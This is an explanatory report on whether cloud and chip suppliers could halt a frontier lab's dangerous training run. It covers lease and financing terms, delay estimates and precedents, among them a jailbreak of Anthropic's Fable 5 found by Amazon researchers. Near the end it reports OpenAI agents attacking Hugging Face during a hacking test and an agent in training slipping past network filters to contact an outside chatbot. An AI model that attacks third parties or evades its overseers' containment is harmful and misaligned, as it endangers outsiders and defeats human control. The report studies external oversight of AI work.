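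Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, so it would lose money if it pushed Anthropic into default. A second company, announced in October, will finance another $63 billion of Broadcom equipment. If Anthropic defaulted on those leases and the equipment sold for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom would have to cover the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. The lenders would also rather keep Anthropic as a tenant, because Google's chips have fewer users than Nvidia's and are harder to lease to someone else.

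| Route | Who controls the machines | When someone else could stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Leased building, lab's own chips | The lab, plus the landlord if it manages the site | After the lab breaks the lease |
| Joint venture | The partner that operates the data centre | On the grounds in its computing contract |
| Chips owned by a financing company | The lab and whoever manages the site | After the lab defaults on the chip lease or breaks the lease on the building |

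On all three routes, the chip maker can withhold only future deliveries, but the power company can disconnect the site. Utilities normally disconnect customers over unpaid bills or to protect the grid, not because of how a customer uses the electricity. Anthropic has promised to use less power when demand peaks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, but that would slow a run for hours, not stop it. The Financial Times also reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which Reuters could not confirm. A lab with its own generators would rely less on the utility and more on its gas supplier.

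### The test case with one main provider or four

Suppose a provider cuts off the founder's 20,000 GPUs on day 45, with half the run still to do. In the first case, those are 80 per cent of his GPUs, and he has another 5,000 elsewhere. In the second, he rents 20,000 GPUs from each of four providers.

The estimates assume that training speed is proportional to the number of GPUs. The founder needs three days to restart on machines he already rents and a week to test a new cluster. Unless the table shows otherwise, he has a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere and all the machines use the same type of chip. In the first version, he trains on his remaining 5,000 GPUs while he waits for a new cluster.

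| What happens after the cut-off | Delay with 80% at one provider | Delay with 25% at each of four |
|---|---|---|
| A new cluster is free after two weeks | 17 days | 3 days |
| A new cluster is free after three months | 74 days | 3 days |
| No new cluster is free | 138 days | 3 days |
| A new cluster is free after two weeks, but the checkpoints are lost | 62 days | 48 days |
| Every other large cluster uses different chips, and adapting the code takes six weeks | 38 days | 45 days |

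With one main provider, even the longest delay is not permanent, because the 5,000 remaining GPUs can do the other half of the work in 180 days, but the founder would have to take them from his customers and researchers. If he refused, a two-week search would delay the run by 21 days, and a three-month search by 97.

In a hypothetical case where one of a lab's four providers cuts it off, the lab moves the dangerous run to another cluster and postpones that cluster's other work. The lab loses a quarter of its compute, but the run is delayed by only three days. To stop the run for much longer, the other providers would also have to refuse the lab, and they could not safely agree to do that under competition law.

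The lab with four providers loses most of the advantage of having several suppliers if its other clusters use chips that its training code doesn't support. It then waits slightly longer than the lab with a main provider, which at least has 5,000 GPUs of the right type. Several suppliers protect a run only if the lab has already tested its training software on their machines.

### When no large cluster is free

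The three-day estimate also assumes that the lab can clear one of its other clusters. This gets harder as runs grow, because a lab that trains on its largest cluster may not have another of that size, however many suppliers it has. If its next largest is half as big, the remaining 45 days of work would take 90.

Renting a replacement could take much longer than the founder's two weeks. Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. When OpenAI ordered 457 megawatts of AMD-based computing from TensorWave in November 2026, it could expect the first machines in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, ServerNews reports. Chip makers' suppliers are also short of capacity. The memory-chip maker Micron has already sold more than three-quarters of its output for its 2027 financial year, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, is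 almost fully booked for 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

A lab with enough money can sometimes get machines sooner. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss that quarter mainly on this expense and on $2 billion of charges for matching donations. A lab cut off by its provider during a shortage could have to pay similarly high prices for replacement machines.

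Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered may also arrive late or not at all. About $213.8 billion of its commitments carry termination rights or conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building. Nscale, a GPU cloud, must still try to raise the money for its part, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's order with Lambda, another GPU cloud, depends on Lambda securing a lease. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027, but SpaceX could take back its first machines by early April.

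Even then, Anthropic could protect its largest run by postponing many smaller experiments, unless that run needed the cluster it had just lost. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at least 66 per cent of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent on serving customers.

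## Cases in which suppliers cut off a customer or raised an alarm

Cloud providers have cut off well-known customers, sometimes within days of a public scandal. In the best-known cases, they objected to what the customer had published or stored, not to an AI model in training. In the closest case involving an AI lab, Amazon reportedly warned US officials in June 2026 about a weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already on sale. The government imposed restrictions the next day, and Anthropic withdrew the model.

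### AWS and WikiLeaks, 2010

WikiLeaks began releasing about 250,000 leaked US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Attackers were flooding its Swedish servers with traffic, so it also rented servers from AWS. On 30 November, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about WikiLeaks. AWS removed WikiLeaks from its servers the next day.

Amazon denied that it stopped hosting WikiLeaks because of the government's inquiry. It cited its terms of service, which required customers to guarantee that they controlled the rights to their content and that the content would not injure anyone. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks did not own the cables and could not have redacted so many of them carefully enough to protect the people they named. Critics replied that US government documents have no copyright. No court had ruled on whether publishing the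 cables was legal.

WikiLeaks was back online from Sweden within hours, and supporters soon copied the site to more than a thousand other addresses. It suffered more when PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations over the next week, because it had few other ways to collect money.

AWS acted here on a prediction of harm, as the founder's provider would have to. But anyone could read the cables and judge the danger, whereas only the founder's lab has seen its test results. AWS could also rely on broader wording than its current acceptable-use policy contains.

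### AWS and Parler, 2021

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, ran entirely on AWS. From November 2020, AWS sent Parler examples of posts that called for violence. After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, some Amazon employees publicly demanded that AWS drop Parler, and Google and Apple removed its app from their stores. On 9 January, AWS wrote that it had reported 98 posts calling for violence and that Parler had no effective way of dealing with them. AWS suspended Parler's service late the next day.

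Parler sued AWS on 11 January, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach and that AWS had conspired with Twitter, which competed with Parler and was also an AWS customer. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that the 30 days applied to one kind of termination, but that another clause let AWS act immediately when a customer violated the acceptable-use policy, and that Parler had not denied that its users' posts violated it. She also rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host violent posts.

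The ruling is encouraging for a provider that acts under a clear rule, because Parler lost even though it said the suspension threatened its survival. It is less helpful to a provider whose terms, like those in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, rule out suspension for a breach of the policy. The founder could also deny that he had broken any rule, an argument Parler did not make.

Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had expected the site to be offline for a week at most, because his engineers had avoided software that worked only on AWS. It took five weeks to return, hosted by a small company called SkySilk. Parler could move its software and data, which AWS had promised to preserve, but other companies did not want it as a customer. They could each decide this without coordinating, because they had all seen the same news.

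### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, 2025

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for the Israeli military. In May, Microsoft had published a review that found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but the company acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

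Microsoft said its standard terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The ministry kept its other services, including those for cybersecurity.

The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith said that they had not opened the customer's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including that the ministry used AI services and used storage in the Netherlands.

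Microsoft could not tell from its records alone that the files were phone calls. The journalists' sources made that claim, and Microsoft then checked whether its records were consistent with it. A provider could check a warning from the founder's staff in much the same way. It could confirm from its invoices that a large run was under way on the dates the staff gave, but not that the model was dangerous.

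The cut-off seems to have come too late to deprive Unit 8200 of its data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use AWS instead. Eight thousand terabytes is about 1,400 times the size of the founder's checkpoint.

### The warning about Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable has stronger safeguards, so Anthropic offered it to the public and gave Mythos only to selected organisations.

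Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He reportedly added that the hacking abilities of other labs' models worried him too.

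On 12 June, US officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A formal order followed at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, an export control, barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models, even those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

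Anthropic complied but thought the order unjustified. It later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all eight could produce the exploit from Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously.

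The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after about 19 days offline. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

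### What is confirmed and what is not

Amazon has not confirmed that it spoke to officials about Fable. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon keeps those discussions private. The claims about Jassy's role therefore come from unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan cite two people familiar with Amazon, and a Reuters report carried by The Standard cites one person.

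| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | Anthropic confirms that Amazon's researchers reported it | How soon Amazon told Anthropic |
| The warning to officials | Anthropic confirms that the government learned of the report before its order | Jassy's calls; calls from at least five other companies |
| The demand to withdraw the models | White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The 90-minute deadline |
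| The export control | Anthropic published its account of the order the same day | A suspected link between China and an organisation with access to Mythos |

The other companies' calls make it hard to tell how much Amazon's warning mattered. The National Security Agency had also been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials already distrusted Anthropic, partly because it had widened access to Mythos beyond a list they had approved. Amazon's warning may have prompted a decision that part of the government already wanted. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected an export control.

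### Why Amazon might prefer a phone call to its contract

Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing and owns part of the company, but it is not known to have used, or threatened to use, its computing contract against Anthropic. Amazon could not have taken Fable off the market by refusing to sell the model, or even by switching off the machines it rented to Anthropic, because Anthropic also offered Fable through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The government's order removed Fable everywhere about a day after Jassy's reported call. At that point, a supplier claiming a breach under terms like those in CoreWeave's contract with Meta would still have been waiting for the cure period to end.

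Amazon gave a warning instead of cutting Anthropic off, which preserved its rental income but put its investment at some risk. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". According to Fortune (2026), the charitable explanation is that Amazon's researchers were genuinely unnerved by what they saw in Fable. But Amazon also sells competing models, so its motives are open to the same suspicion as those of SpaceX, whose owner has said he may reclaim Anthropic's machines if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Amazon helped Anthropic review the report, and Anthropic remained one of its large customers.

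Amazon could test Fable because Anthropic had released it. The founder's provider would have to learn of the danger from someone inside the lab, and its confidentiality terms might then forbid it from telling the government. Confidentiality would be less of a problem for a company reporting its own tests of a product on sale.

Officials would then need a legal power to stop him. An export control might slow the run if many of his engineers were foreign, because it would bar them from working with the model. Jimmy Goodrich, an export-control expert quoted in The Standard, complained that the Fable order did this to Anthropic's Canadian and British researchers. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The order restricted access to models and did not require anyone to switch off machines, so a similar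 order against OpenAI would not by itself have let CoreWeave suspend the service.

The episode led suppliers and a lab to start work on a common standard. Anthropic is drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
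- how easily others could find it

A published score would make it harder for a supplier to invent a danger, or for a lab to dismiss a real one. The score would need changes before anyone could use it on a training run, because its last two measures concern outsiders who bypass a released model's safeguards. A model in training may have no safeguards and no outside users.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

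Earlier in 2026, the US government had pressured Anthropic for the opposite reason, that it imposed too many safety conditions. After Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

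On 27 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest cloud customers. As Herrera and Nolan describe it, the designation itself was narrower. It barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon, but did not stop them from renting machines to Anthropic.

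Several suppliers increased their business with Anthropic over the next few months. CoreWeave and Amazon made new deals with it in April, and SpaceX, a large military contractor, did so in May. If officials privately pressed any of these companies to drop Anthropic, they did not prevent the deals.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless" and blocked it, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic had a second case pending in Washington over a separate designation. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld a designation, presumably the one in the Washington case, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

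In this dispute, Anthropic was the supplier trying to restrict a customer. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's conditions could disable military systems during an operation. A cloud provider that stopped a lab's training run might face the same argument if the military relied on that lab's models. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, and most cloud providers have far more government business to lose than Anthropic had.

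### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to METR's investigation in August. The agents attacked another company, whereas the founder's case involved only a worrying test result.

Even so, a supplier would have had little time to react. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Under a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI, the supplier would also have needed a binding order to suspend service.

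OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training of its most capable models. OpenAI itself decided to stop training over safety, which the founder refuses to do.

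Some suppliers commented publicly on the wider debate in September. Amazon said that labs should release models only when they were safe and thoroughly tested, but it did not call for a slowdown, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*. Microsoft's head favoured a more measured pace. Nvidia's chief executive thought that each company should assess and control its own risks, which would leave the founder to manage the risks of the run. In these statements, none of the companies offered to withhold computing from a lab that went too fast.

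### What moved the suppliers

All three cut-offs followed publicity, which explains their timing better than the suppliers' contracts do. AWS had known about violent posts on Parler for weeks before the Capitol attack. Microsoft had been hearing from protesting employees for months before the Guardian's article. The Fable warning differed because Amazon reportedly acted on its own researchers' findings before the public knew of them.

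| Case | What the supplier knew | From the trigger to the stop | How long the customer was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | Documents anyone could read | 3 days after publication began | Hours |
| Parler | Posts that users could see | 4 days after the Capitol attack | About 5 weeks |
| Unit 8200 | Press reports and its own business records | 50 days after the article | Probably briefly, since it reportedly moved its data first |
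| Fable 5 | Its own tests of a released model | 3 days after the release, by government order | About 19 days |

Government pressure may have influenced Amazon's decision to cut off WikiLeaks, though Amazon denies it. In the Fable case, the government made the decision. There is less evidence that suppliers acted out of fear of lawsuits. US law largely protected AWS from liability for what Parler's users wrote, and nobody had charged WikiLeaks with a crime. Microsoft may have faced more legal risk because it held the recordings in the EU, where data-protection law is strict.

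The suppliers also lost little revenue. WikiLeaks and Parler were tiny customers for AWS, and Microsoft kept the rest of the Israeli defence ministry's business. The founder's provider would have much more to lose. But these are only the cases that became public. If a provider quietly declined a lab's next order, the news would not report it, and providers may have done this more often than outsiders know.

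Neither the three cut-offs nor the Fable warning concerned a training run. In each case, people outside the customer's organisation could see the posts, read the documents, test the model or describe the recordings to a journalist. Outsiders cannot normally examine or describe a model halfway through training.
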